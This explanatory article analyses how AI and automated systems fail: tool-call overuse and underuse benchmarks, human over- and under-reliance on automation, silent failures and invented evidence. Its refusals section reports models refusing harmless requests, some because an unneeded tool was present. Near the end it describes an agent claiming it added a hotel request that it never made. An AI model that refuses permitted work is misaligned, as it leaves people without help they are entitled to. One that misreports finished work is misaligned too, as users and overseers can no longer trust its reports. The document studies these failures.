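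The same trade-off applies to health chatbots that advise people where to seek care. Sending someone with a cold to an emergency department is over-triage, and telling someone with a heart attack to wait is under-triage. If a missed emergency is 99 times as bad as a needless visit, the chatbot should recommend emergency care whenever the chance of an emergency exceeds 1%. Many of the people it sent would then turn out not to need emergency care, even if the chatbot was working well. The overall share of wrong advice would not show this, just as accuracy does not show it for the insurer.

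### When AI agents call tools

An AI agent must decide whether to answer from what it learned in training or to call a tool. A needless call wastes time and money, while skipping a necessary one can lead to a wrong answer.

Soni (2026), in *ToolFailBench*, tested 19 models on 1,000 tasks in finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and property. A tool was necessary for 750 of them, and its result contradicted what a model would probably remember, so a model that relied on memory would give itself away. The other 250 were control tasks, which came with the same tools but needed none. A program and two language models labelled each response by majority vote, using four failure labels:

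- **Tool-Skip:** the model does not call a tool it needs.
- **Result-Ignore:** it calls the tool but does not use the result.
- **Output-Fabrication:** it calls the tool but adds invented details.
- **Unnecessary-Tool-Use:** it calls a tool on a control task.

Tool-Skip is underuse, and Unnecessary-Tool-Use is overuse. Result-Ignore and Output-Fabrication occur after the model has correctly decided to call the tool. Invented details are part of a wider problem with wrong outputs that look right.

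| Model | Needed calls skipped | Results ignored | Control tasks with a needless call | Control tasks answered correctly without a tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 24.2% | 11.2% | 77.7% | 8.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 18.6% | 2.0% | 0% | 98.0% |

Llama makes more needless tool calls than the other model and also skips more necessary ones. If it were just quicker to call a tool, it would skip fewer necessary calls. Like the first sepsis alarm, it is poor at telling which cases call for action. The two models are about the same size, so size does not explain the difference.

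The benchmark ranks models by how often they use tools correctly when they need them. Llama-3.1-70B scored 62.6%, moderately below Qwen2.5-72B's 79.0%. The ranking doesn't measure unnecessary tool calls, which Llama makes on most of the tasks that need no tools.

Every model on the list except two Llama models made needless calls on fewer than 2% of control tasks. But even the best model, Grok-4.3, skipped 12% of the calls it needed to make. On this evidence, underuse is the more common problem, although other researchers have found the reverse.

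### Need depends on the model

In ToolFailBench, the tasks that need a tool are fixed in advance, but a strong model can do sums that a weak one can't. Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, therefore defined need separately for each model. They had the model attempt every question ten times without tools, and counted it as needing a tool for any question it got wrong at least once. They then offered the model a calculator or a search tool and recorded whether it made a call.

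The models made the wrong choice on 26.5% to 54.0% of 4,000 arithmetic problems and 30.8% to 41.8% of 817 factual questions.

| Model | Arithmetic: needless calls | Arithmetic: missed calls | Factual: needless calls | Factual: missed calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 38.2% | 3.5% | 13.2% | 17.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 12.0% | 14.5% | 23.1% | 18.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.4% | 30.1% | 14.9% | 15.9% |
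| Llama-3.2-3B | 15.0% | 39.0% | 12.7% | 20.1% |

Qwen3-8B overuses the calculator but slightly underuses search. Instructing it to call tools less often would improve its decisions on arithmetic questions but probably worsen them on factual ones.

The definition of need is strict. A model that answers a question correctly 95% of the time has only a 60% chance of getting it right ten times in a row (0.95¹⁰), so it would often count as needing a tool. Whether it actually needs one depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do compared with the resources a call uses. For a casual question, 95% may be good enough, and some of the "missed" calls in the table would then be sensible decisions not to use the tool.

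Cheng and colleagues also investigated where the wrong choices came from. They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict from a model's internal state whether it needed a tool, and another to predict whether it would call one. In the large majority of wrong choices by the two models they traced, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, the internal state indicated the right choice but the model did something else. Just before the model responded, the internal patterns for needing a tool and for calling one were almost unrelated.

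A probe can find information that the model doesn't use, so "the model knew" is a generous interpretation. Even so, when the researchers used the probe to force or block calls on new questions, Qwen3-8B's rate of wrong choices in arithmetic fell from 41.6% to 9.4%. The improvement was smaller on factual questions, where the wording gives fewer clues to the difficulty. Llama-3.1-8B's rate on those questions fell from 28.7% to 15.9%.

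### Why prompts that cut needless calls also cut needed ones

Two other studies found that models overuse tools by default. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on tasks at three levels of difficulty, from easy (such as 20 + 20) to hard (such as trillion-scale arithmetic). With no instructions about how often to use tools, Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 tool calls on 750 easy tasks.

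*The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (Zeng, You and colleagues, 2026) found that models made an average of 0.93 tool calls per question on school mathematics problems they could usually solve without tools. Access to tools also lowered average accuracy on these problems from 93.2% to 86.4% among leading commercial and open models such as GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2. A small part of the fall may come from how the researchers chose the problems. They classed a problem as easy if the model had done well on it without tools, and some of those good results would have been luck.

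These findings conflict with the low rates of needless calls in ToolFailBench, but the tests differ. Soni's prompt told models when to call a tool and when to answer directly, while the default prompt used by Sun and colleagues did not. A calculator is also a more plausible choice for an easy sum than a specialist database is for a question that has no use for it. A model's rate of overuse therefore applies only to the prompt and the kind of unnecessary call tested.

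The obvious remedy is to tell the model that tools are expensive and that it should use them sparingly. Sun and colleagues tested this against their own method, which uses a probe of the model's internal state to choose whether the model's answer begins by saying that it needs a tool or that it doesn't. The table compares both approaches with the default prompt, averaged over the six models.

| Method | Easy: change in calls per task | Easy: change in accuracy | Hard: change in calls per task | Hard: change in accuracy |
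|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Use sparingly" prompt | −0.55 | −6.3 points | −0.35 | −11.1 points |
| Probe | −0.66 | −1.1 points | −0.24 | −0.8 points |

The prompt makes the model less likely to call any tool but doesn't help it identify which calls are necessary. It works like a higher threshold on the same poor ranking of calls. The probe ranks calls better, so it removes more of the needless ones and fewer of the needed ones. Its threshold is also adjustable, whereas a prompt allows only a few settings, some of which had nearly the same effect. Llama-3.3-70B was an exception, since the prompt reduced its calls with almost no loss of accuracy on hard tasks.

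Prompting the model to reason first about whether it needed a tool helped only partly. With Llama-3.1-8B, it reduced accuracy from 79.5% to 31.2% because the model described tool calls instead of making them.

Researchers disagree about why models call tools they don't need. Zeng and colleagues believe models misjudge what they know, because the number of calls hardly falls as a model's unaided accuracy rises. But that pattern would also appear if models judged their knowledge correctly and failed to act on it. Only the probe studies can separate the two explanations, and their results favour a failure to act, at least in the fairly small models they examined.

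Training can also contribute to overuse. Zeng and colleagues report that rewarding a model only for its final answer makes it call tools increasingly often. The cost formula predicts this. If a needless call carries no penalty, *C*_FP is zero and so is the threshold, so the model should call a tool whenever it has any chance of helping. When they included efficiency in the reward, calls fell by 66.7% in a smaller model and 60.7% in a larger one, with no loss of accuracy.

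### Refusals

A chatbot can also overuse refusal by refusing harmless requests, which researchers call over-refusal, or underuse it by granting harmful ones. Harmful requests are rare on most services, so the base rate matters here as well. Suppose 100 out of 100,000 requests are harmful, and a model refuses 95% of those and 1% of the harmless ones. It will grant 5 harmful requests and refuse 999 harmless ones, so 91% of its refusals will be mistakes.

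Whether it is acceptable to refuse 999 harmless requests to stop 95 harmful ones depends on the harm. It may be worthwhile if the 95 people wanted instructions for a weapon, but not if they wanted rude limericks. A single threshold for every subject will therefore be too strict for some and too lax for others.

Over-refusal often happens because a harmless request resembles a harmful one, as when a programmer asks how to kill a process on a computer. Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Get in the Way*, found that giving a model a tool can also trigger it. They asked six models simple questions, such as "Which planet is closest to the Sun?", with and without a related tool that could not answer the question. The models answered 98.2% correctly without the tool and 63.5% with it. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite could name the instrument that measures wind speed when it had no tool,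 but once it had a weather tool, it replied that it could only provide weather information.

The researchers then added an instruction explaining that tools are optional and do not limit what the model may answer.

| Model | Correct, no tool | Correct, unneeded tool | Correct, unneeded tool and instruction | Used a needed tool: before → after instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 99.4% | 23.4% | 64.4% | 85.8% → 90.0% |
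| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8% | 65.6% | 93.4% | 98.2% → 98.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94.8% | 38.0% | 83.6% | 100% → 99.6% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 95.8% | 94.6% | 95.2% | 94.4% → 72.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 99.6% | 100% | 97.6% | 99.6% → 89.8% |

The instruction helped the models that had stopped answering. GPT-OSS 20B and Grok 4.1 Fast barely had this problem, and after the instruction they used tools less often when a task required them. A company that changed models but kept its old prompt could therefore cause underuse with an instruction meant to fix overuse.

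Some of the lost answers came from needless tool calls rather than refusals. Llama 3.3 70B called the irrelevant tool in 76% of trials, which explains many of its failures. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite called it in only 8%, so it would have scored well on a test that checked only for needless calls, even though it failed to answer three-quarters of the questions.

Models also grant requests they should refuse. Razin and colleagues saw one do this after preference training meant to strengthen its refusals. Cheng and colleagues cite 2025 research in which models granted harmful requests even though their internal states indicated that the requests were harmful, much like the models that needed a tool and didn't call it. Refusing too often and refusing too rarely don't always trade off. Paturi and colleagues cite another 2025 study in which training models to reason about requests reduced over-refusal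 without weakening safety.

### Testing in matched pairs

A system that held every claim would score perfectly on a test made up only of fraudulent claims, as would a chatbot that sent everyone to hospital on a test made up only of medical emergencies. A test therefore needs to pair each case that calls for the action with a similar case that does not.

The two cases should be as similar as possible apart from the detail that matters. The insurer could pair a claim whose repair invoice is dated before the accident with the same claim whose invoice is dated after it. A chatbot's test could pair chest pain that spreads to the arm with soreness after lifting boxes. Paturi and colleagues built 500 pairs this way, such as "Convert 100 USD to EUR", which needs the currency tool, and "What is the currency code for the euro?", which does not.

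A system should pass a pair of claims, one fraudulent and one valid, only if it gets both right. If its errors on the two are independent, the share of pairs it passes is the share of fraudulent claims it catches multiplied by the share of valid claims it pays.

| Version | Fraud caught | Valid claims paid | Pairs passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never holds a claim | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Holds too few | 40% | 99% | 40% |
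| As first described | 90% | 95% | 86% |
| Holds too many | 90% | 80% | 72% |
| Holds every claim | 100% | 0% | 0% |

A system that held claims at random would pass at most 25% of pairs, however often it held them. The analyst should still report the two error rates separately, because the number of pairs passed doesn't show whether the system holds claims too often or too rarely.

Matched pairs are good for finding faults but don't predict results in normal use. A valid claim written to resemble a fraudulent one is harder to judge than most, so the system will probably hold more than 5% of them. Half the claims in the test are fraudulent, so even if the system held only 5% of the valid ones, 95% of its holds would be correct, compared with 27% in an ordinary month. To estimate the figure for an ordinary month, the insurer needs a random sample of real claims, including some that the system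 has paid.

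## Overuse and underuse by people: relying on the system too much or too little

The insurer could set its threshold perfectly and still lose the benefit because of how its investigators respond to holds. One might confirm every hold without checking it, while another might release held claims unread because most holds are unnecessary. Researchers studied both habits in pilots, ships' officers and factory operators long before language models existed.

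### Use, misuse, disuse and abuse

In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley set out four terms that researchers still use.

| Term | Meaning | Influences they name | At the insurer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | Choosing to switch automation on or off | Trust, mental workload, risk | An investigator decides whether to read the system's file |
| Misuse | Relying on it too much | Workload, the system's reliability and consistency, how noticeable its status display is | She confirms a hold without opening the documents |
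| Disuse | Neglecting or underusing it | False alarms | She ignores the file and starts from scratch |
| Abuse | Automating a function without due regard for how it affects people's performance | Choices by designers and managers | A manager lets the system hold 670 claims when two people can check 320 |

Misuse in this sense corresponds to overuse by people and involves no bad intent. Disuse corresponds to underuse. Abuse can cause both misuse and disuse, because it leaves people with whatever work the designers did not automate.

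Overuse takes two forms, according to a review of automation's pitfalls in *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022). In an error of commission, a person follows bad advice although other evidence contradicts it, as when an investigator believes the invented invoice is real. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the system gave no warning. The insurer makes this error every month when it assumes that the claims the system paid were valid.

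### How people decide whether to rely on a system

*A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001), a report for the US Army, explains reliance through cognitive, social and motivational processes. The cognitive process is automation bias, in which people save effort by accepting the system's answer instead of looking for evidence. In the social process, people compare how good they think the system is with how good they think they are. The motivational process is effort, which tends to fall when people are tired, bored or busy, or feel unneeded. In one study cited in the report, people relied too much on automatic monitoring only when they also had two manual tasks to do.

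When people compare a system's ability with their own, they can misjudge both. They tend to overrate themselves, and at first they expect a great deal of machines. Before one experiment, participants predicted that an automated aid would make about 14 errors in 200 attempts and a human helper about 46.

In the experiments, students looked at about 200 photographs of terrain for three-quarters of a second each and judged whether a camouflaged soldier was present. One group saw the aid's answer before giving their own. Their error rate was 27% when the aid was wrong and 13% when it was right, and the aid's accuracy (60%, 75% or 90%) made no difference. Dzindolet and colleagues interpret the gap as overuse, but some of it could have arisen because the aid failed on harder photographs, which the students would have got wrong anyway.

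Other students answered first and saw the aid's answer afterwards. At the end, they chose whether their own answers or the aid's would determine a small reward. Even among those who had learned that the aid was far more accurate, 81% chose their own. Dzindolet and colleagues conclude that seeing the advice first leads to overuse and that answering first leads to underuse. But the two groups also faced different decisions. Accepting advice about one photograph risks less than letting a machine's whole record determine a reward. Some students also felt they should earn the reward themselves.

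### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

On 9 June 1995, the cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston with 1,509 people aboard. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Safety Recommendation* (1997), the cable to the ship's GPS antenna came loose about 52 minutes later. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates position from speed and heading without accounting for wind or current. For the next 33 hours the ship drifted west while the display on the bridge showed it on course. It ran aground near Nantucket, 17 miles from where the officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

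The receiver had signalled the failure. The NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) describes a one-second series of chirps, followed by the letters "SOL" and "DR" on a screen three inches high. The officers knew what the letters meant but testified that they had not seen them. The receiver also marked its data as invalid, but the autopilot's software did not read the mark.

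The officers relied instead on an alarm that compared the GPS position with the autopilot's own estimate and sounded if the two differed by more than 200 metres. After the cable failed, both positions came from the same compass and speed readings, so they agreed almost exactly and the alarm did not sound.

Several other checks failed too. The officers plotted the ship's position on a chart every hour, but they took the coordinates from the GPS, so the plotted positions had the same error. A separate radio navigation system was working, but nobody compared the two positions carefully. The depth alarm was set to 0 metres, for use in harbour, instead of the usual 3. The chief officer saw a buoy on the radar roughly where he expected one and did not confirm which it was. The second officer never saw the next buoy but told the captain he had, because the GPS showed the ship on track. When lookouts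 reported red lights, and later blue and white water ahead, he did nothing.

The NTSB concluded that the officers were in effect "sailing the map display". The system had been reliable for three and a half years, so they may have thought they did not need a second source of position. The investigators also blamed the shipping company for poor training and criticised the design of the equipment, which Parasuraman and Riley would call abuse. An analyst who recorded only that the officers trusted the GPS too much would leave in place an alarm that could not detect the failure.

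### Paper mills and a bank

Lee and See, in *Trust in Automation*, contrast the Royal Majesty with paper mills where some operators underused automation, rejecting automatic controllers and so losing much of their potential benefit. The case comes from Shoshana Zuboff's 1988 book about computers at work. According to The Christian Science Monitor's review of the book, *Computer transformations in the world of workers*, operators who had learned over years to check the pulp directly had to monitor it on a screen instead. Some depended on a machine they didn't trust. The same change led others to overuse the machine, relying on it so completely that they could not recognise a problem on the factory floor unless it appeared on the screen.

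*Psychological and Organizational Implications of Computer-Mediated Work* (Zuboff, 1981) gives a clearer example of underuse. A bank installed a system to do its analysts' routine credit calculations, but six months later none of the 20 analysts had used it. They regarded the calculations as part of their thinking, and one asked why he should let a machine do it for him.

Distrust of a system is sometimes justified. Another worker Zuboff describes, a data analyst, repeated the computer's calculations by hand, which nearly doubled the time a report took. But the system did sometimes garble or lose her data. Before listing underuse as a failure, the person doing the failure-mode analysis should find out how often the system is wrong on the cases people refuse to leave to it.

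Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what the system can do. They say it should also be specific, so that it differs between functions. Suppose the insurer's system ranked domestic claims well and foreign ones backwards. An investigator who trusted it equally for all claims would rely on it too much for foreign claims, too little for domestic ones, or both.

### Why reliable systems make rare failures harder to catch

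An investigator who finds a false citation in one of every ten files has a reason to keep checking. If only one file in 100 has a false citation, she will usually check dozens in a row and find nothing, and the checks will start to seem a waste of time.

Suppose the system cites false evidence in 100 of every 1,000 files and the investigators catch 80 of them, leaving 20. The supplier then reduces the errors to 10 in every 1,000 files, but the investigators now check so little that they catch only two, leaving eight. The system makes 90% fewer errors, but the number that get past the investigators falls by only 60%. The improvement is still worth having, but anyone who assumes that the investigators will still catch 80% of errors will overestimate its benefit.

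Experiments suggest that overuse depends on whether a system's reliability stays constant, as well as on how high it is. In flight-simulation studies that Dzindolet and colleagues review, one group used an automatic monitor that was always 87.5% reliable, another used one that was always 56.25% reliable, and others used one that switched between those levels every ten minutes. People relied too much on both constant monitors. Those whose monitor varied relied on it appropriately, perhaps because the changes kept them alert. Other studies found more overuse with more reliable systems, so the evidence is mixed.

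People are often poorly prepared when a rare failure occurs. Bainbridge (1983) pointed out that an operator usually has to take over because something has already gone wrong, so she needs more skill than usual and a lighter workload. Automation tends to leave her with less skill and a heavier workload. De Winter and colleagues cite an experiment in which drivers braked later in an emergency after using automation that had been 100% reliable than after using automation that had been 50% reliable. In another, people who had not practised a tracking task for one or two years recovered their skill in about 15 minutes. That is fast enough for an investigator returning to manual checks, but too slow for a driver who has two seconds to react.

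### Why false alarms make people ignore true ones

Researchers call this the cry-wolf effect. Suppose the insurer's two investigators grow tired of needless holds. They check only the first 320 of the month's 670 held claims, which is all they have time for, and release the rest unread. They would find about 86 of the 180 frauds among the held claims. If the system held only the 200 most suspicious claims, they could check them all and find 120 frauds. The insurer would catch more fraud with this stricter threshold, even though the system would flag less of it.

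Dzindolet and colleagues cite a mathematical analysis with a similar result. The best threshold for an automated monitor alone was not the best for the monitor and a person together. They also report that telling people how trustworthy an alarm was reduced the cry-wolf effect, though this can work only if the alarm is trustworthy.

### Measuring the two errors separately

A person who relies on a system well accepts its advice when it is right and rejects it when it is wrong. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, measure the two abilities separately. The person gives an answer, sees the advice and then gives a final answer. The researchers count only the cases where the first answer and the advice differ, and calculate

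relative AI reliance = switches to right advice / cases where the person was first wrong and the advice right

relative self-reliance = refusals to switch to wrong advice / cases where the person was first right and the advice wrong

Suppose an investigator judges claims from the documents alone and then sees the system's recommendation. In 40 cases she is wrong at first and the system is right, and she switches to its answer in 28 of them (28 / 40 = 0.70). In another 20 she is right at first and the system is wrong, and she keeps her answer in 9 (9 / 20 = 0.45). The table compares her with a colleague and with two simple rules.

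| | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance | Share of advice accepted | Right in the end, of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investigator | 0.70 | 0.45 | 65% | 37 |
| Colleague | 0.95 | 0.95 | 65% | 57 |
| Always switch | 1.00 | 0 | 100% | 40 |
| Never switch | 0 | 1.00 | 0% | 20 |

The investigator and her colleague both accept 65% of the advice, so a single reliance rate would not distinguish them. But the colleague is right in 57 of the 60 cases, while the investigator is right in 37, three fewer than if she had accepted all the advice. Schemmer and colleagues set a demanding standard for appropriate reliance, requiring the person and the system together to do better than either would alone. Only the colleague meets it on these cases.

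A study of overuse and underuse needs to record each person's answer before they see the system's advice. Otherwise, when an investigator and the system give the same correct answer, researchers can't tell whether she followed the advice or reached the conclusion herself. The soldier experiment had this weakness, because the students who saw the advice first never recorded what they would have answered without it.

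The measure leaves out cases where the advice confirms a person's mistake, which can do as much harm as advice that causes one. It also cannot describe officers who never form their own position. The samples are often small, and with only 20 cases, a score of 0.45 is compatible with a true rate from about 0.26 to 0.66.

### Do people abandon algorithms that make mistakes?

Dietvorst and colleagues found in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015) that people lose confidence in an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. Participants staked money on either an algorithm's forecasts or a person's. Those who had watched the algorithm make forecasts were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it do better than the person.

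Whether people know about the errors may explain the apparent contradiction with the evidence of overuse. Dietvorst's participants could see the mistakes, while nobody on the bridge of the Royal Majesty knew that the position was wrong. High expectations may also contribute, since someone who expects a machine to be right 93% of the time will be disappointed by one that is right 80% of the time.

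Later work narrowed the claim. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Dietvorst and colleagues found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. In *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), Logg and colleagues found that people gave advice more weight when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a person. This preference was weaker among experts and when people were choosing between the algorithm's estimate and their own.

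People don't always use a system less after seeing its record. In the soldier experiments, feedback showing that the aid was better than the student reduced underuse. In a simulated juice factory that Dzindolet and colleagues describe, participants rarely switched between manual and automatic control, even after a failure. An analyst therefore shouldn't assume that a visible mistake will correct overuse or cause people to abandon the system.

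### Explanations, confidence scores and answering first

The most popular remedy is to have the system explain its advice. Schemmer and colleagues tested this in a randomised experiment in which 200 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Each person judged 16 reviews, chosen so that the advice was wrong for eight. One group saw only the advice, and the other also saw which words had influenced it.

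| | Advice only | Advice with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| Relative self-reliance | 71.9% | 69.5% |
| Accuracy before advice | 55.5% | 53.9% |
| Accuracy after advice | 53.9% | 56.3% |

Explanations made people more willing to accept correct advice. The fall in self-reliance was small enough to be due to chance, and the researchers conclude that explanations did more than increase reliance in general. This is plausible, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a fall of about 10 points, which would cancel the benefit. Even with explanations, people rejected correct advice 61% of the time when they needed it, and their final accuracy was not significantly better than their accuracy without advice.

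Earlier studies disagree on whether explanations improve reliance. Of the ten results that Schemmer and colleagues list from five studies, three showed better reliance, three showed worse and four showed no change. Highlighting the words or features behind each piece of advice helped in two studies, did harm in two and had no effect in one. An explanation can expose a mistake, but it can also make the system look competent. The invented invoice in the insurer's file shows this danger, because it is itself an explanation.

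*Follow Me, Everything Is Alright (or Not)* reports a randomised experiment in which 126 people classified images. Showing them explanations together with confidence scores made them better at rejecting wrong advice but worse at accepting right advice. They became more sceptical in general, much as a prompt to use tools sparingly makes a language model skip tool calls it needs. Because the explanations and scores were shown together, the experiment cannot show which caused the change. A confidence score can help people only if it is lower when the system is wrong, but language models that overlook a "not" are often very confident.

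Asking people to answer before they see the advice prevents them from copying it and provides the data for measuring reliance. But it may encourage them to defend their first answer. Everyone in the hotel experiment answered first, and they accepted right advice less than 40% of the time. The experiment had no group that saw the advice first, so we can't tell how much the order contributed to this.

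Examining the documents before reading the files also takes time, and the insurer's investigators could not do it for every held claim. They could do it for 30 held claims chosen at random each month, which would take about a tenth of their hours and show whether they were relying on the system too much or too little. For the rest, limiting the number of holds would probably help more than a better explanation.

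### Putting the user into the failure table

The insurer's FMEA table listed "investigator reads the file" as a control. The table also needs rows for the investigator and her manager, based on a statement of what each should do. The investigator's statement could be "open every page that the file cites before confirming or releasing a hold".

| Person and kind | Failure mode | Cause | Effect | How to detect it | Repair |
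|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investigator, overuse | Confirms a hold without opening the documents | Too many holds, and files that are usually right | Valid claim stays on hold | Compare her first answers with her final ones on a random sample | Limit holds to the number she can check |
| Investigator, underuse | Releases a hold unread | Most holds are needless | Insurer pays a fraud that the system caught | Recheck a sample of released claims | Hold fewer weak cases, and tell her how often holds are right |
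| Insurer, overuse | Treats every paid claim as valid | The system gives no warning | Missed fraud stays hidden | Investigate a random sample of paid claims | Make the sample a monthly task |
| Manager, abuse | Lowers the threshold without adding staff | Confirmed holds look like proof of accuracy | Investigators check less | Compare hours needed with hours available | Require a workload estimate before any change |

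The cause column should describe working conditions that the insurer can change, not an investigator's carelessness. The analyst should record how often each human check catches an error, which the insurer can measure by planting known errors. Until the insurer has done this, the table should list the check as untested.

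## Wrong outputs that look right: kinds, causes and frequency

Every check in the insurer's failure table works only if a wrong output looks different from a right one. When the two look the same, a careful investigator does no better than a careless one, and the error remains until somebody notices the harm it causes.

### When every measurement looks normal

*Evaluation Blindness*, published in August 2026, turns this into a definition. Suppose the insurer tracks the number of holds, the share that investigators confirm and the time each claim takes, and knows how these figures look when the system is healthy. The insurer is blind to a failure if the system is failing and all three figures still look healthy. In the formula, *s* is the state of the system and *M* is the set of measurements in use:

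δ(*s*, *M*) = 1 if at least one measurement in *M* is abnormal, and 0 if none is

A failure with δ = 0 is invisible only to that set of measurements.

The blindness is incidental if a check could reveal the failure but nobody has installed it. The invented invoice is an example, because a short program could compare each citation with the page. The blindness is structural if no check built from the available signals could reveal the failure. For example, if a fraudster forges an invoice that agrees with the rest of the claim in every detail, no check of the documents can detect the forgery, and the insurer needs a new source of information, such as a phone call to the garage.

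The line between structural and incidental blindness is hard to draw, even in the paper's main example. A widely used program for training language models calculated one term wrongly, yet the usual training curves looked normal. A contributor found the mistake by comparing the code with a published specification. The paper calls this blindness structural, but one of its remedies is to audit ratios that the program was already calculating, which would make the blindness incidental. An analyst should ask someone who knows the system well what else the system could record before deciding that a failure is undetectable.

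The definition also assumes that somebody knows what healthy readings look like. If a system has been wrong since its first day, the readings people treat as normal already include the failure. The insurer has paid about 20 fraudulent claims every month since the launch, so another month with 20 looks normal.

Priyanka Bajaj, who wrote the paper, also estimated how often failures are silent. Bajaj collected 36 incidents from public records such as court documents, regulatory filings, company reports and news stories, and counted an incident as silent if no alert fired and an audit, manual review or complaint revealed it. Nineteen of the 36 were silent, or 53%. This figure excludes 14 composites that Bajaj added based on anonymised company experience.

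Five of those 19 were silent by definition, because the part that failed was the evaluation itself. Without that category, the share is 14 of 31, or 45%. The choice of incidents matters more, because courts and regulators deal mainly with serious harm. Minor failures are therefore scarce in the sample, and failures that nobody has discovered are missing. Silent failures are a large part of the public record, but the insurer could not use this figure to estimate how many of its own failures are silent.

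### A permitted rate for misleading information

Aviation sets a limit on this kind of failure. A pilot landing by satellite navigation in cloud cannot see how far the displayed position is from the true one. The receiver calculates a protection level, a distance that the error should almost never exceed, and warns the pilot if it is above the alert limit fixed for the approach. For approaches down to about 200 feet, the vertical alert limit can be 35 metres.

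| True vertical error | Protection level | Result with a 35-metre limit |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 20 m | Safe, with no warning |
| 5 m | 40 m | Needless warning |
| 50 m | 40 m | Justified warning |
| 50 m | 20 m | Hazardously misleading information |

Only the case in the last row is dangerous without appearing so. Under International Civil Aviation Organization standards, it may happen in no more than two of every 10 million such approaches. An error counts towards this limit only if the system fails to give a warning within six seconds, however large the error is.

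*Evaluation Blindness* proposes a similar "failure budget" for AI. It allows one weighted failure per 1,000 requests in decisions such as medical triage, and five per 1,000 in customer services such as help with claims. But the budget counts only the failures that a company observes, whereas the aviation limit also covers those that nobody observes, so a company could stay within the budget by checking less.

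The insurer could adopt a limit of its own, such as one undetected false file in every 1,000. To be 95% sure that the system meets this limit, the investigators would have to check about 3,000 files against the documents and find no errors. At an hour per file, that would take two people more than nine months. Aviation engineers cannot run enough test landings to confirm a limit of one in five million, so they also have to analyse each possible fault and estimate how likely the warning system is to miss it.

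### Invented evidence in the right form

The best-known case is *Mata v. Avianca*. A passenger sued the airline over a knee injury, and in 2023 his lawyers filed a brief citing six court decisions that did not exist. ChatGPT had generated them, with plausible names, courts and dates. When Avianca's lawyers could not find the cases, the lawyer who had done the research asked ChatGPT whether one of them was real, and got the answer that it was and could be found in the main legal databases. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000.

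This was incidental blindness, since a search of any legal database would have exposed the citations as false. The lawyer checked them, but with the same source that had made the mistake. The position alarm on the Royal Majesty had the same weakness, because it compared two positions calculated from the same readings.

In a case CNN reported on 18 September 2026, a false finding nearly caused an armed confrontation. According to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), the US military prepared to intercept a Chinese ship in the Middle East after an intelligence report indicated that it was carrying components related to nuclear weapons. An analyst had asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest. Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* reports that the chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts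 and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report.

Military aircraft were already in the air when officials examined the report more closely, discovered how the analyst had produced it and stopped the operation. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* adds that, according to CNN's sources, similar errors had happened before.

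The second use of AI put the finding into a format that commanders trusted, without making the finding more reliable. Had it stayed a chatbot's answer on an analyst's screen, somebody might have asked where it came from. All these accounts rest on a single CNN story with four anonymous sources, and the Pentagon had not commented. According to the news agency Report (2026), CNN could not find out what the cargo really was, so it is unclear whether the chatbot invented its conclusion or misread a real entry in the manifest.

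### A right answer reached by an invalid route

Sometimes a system reaches the right answer by a faulty method. Checking its answers won't reveal the fault until the system handles a case where the method fails.

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a model to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from two sources, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). About 34% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with only about 1% of the NIH images. On new images from the same two sources, the model had an AUC of 0.93, but simply rating every Mount Sinai patient as higher-risk than every NIH patient would have had an AUC of 0.86. A similar model could identify which institution an image came from more than 99.9% of the time. On images from a third institution, where identifying the source could not help, the pneumonia model's AUC fell to 0.82.

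No test on images from the first two sources could have revealed this, because information about the hospital did help with those images. The insurer's equivalent is a file that gives an invented reason for holding a claim that is in fact fraudulent. The hold counts as a success and investigators trust the files more, but inventing reasons in the same way leads to a needless hold on the next customer's claim.

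### A task reported as done

In Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job*, a traveller asks an agent to request a quiet hotel room. The agent looks up the booking and replies that it has added the request. But the field for special requests is still empty, and the traveller finds out only on arrival.

ThinkingBox is a testing system that checks the records for this failure. Each run starts with a fresh copy of a fictional company's databases. A second language model plays the customer and gives details such as a booking number only when the agent asks. At the end, a program compares the databases with the state they should be in, regardless of the steps the agent took. A judge model checks the few requirements that the databases don't record, such as telling the customer that the hotel does not guarantee a quiet room. The 507 tasks cover retail, travel,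 car insurance, and internal support at an online bank and a consulting firm. Microsoft ran each task 20 times with each model.

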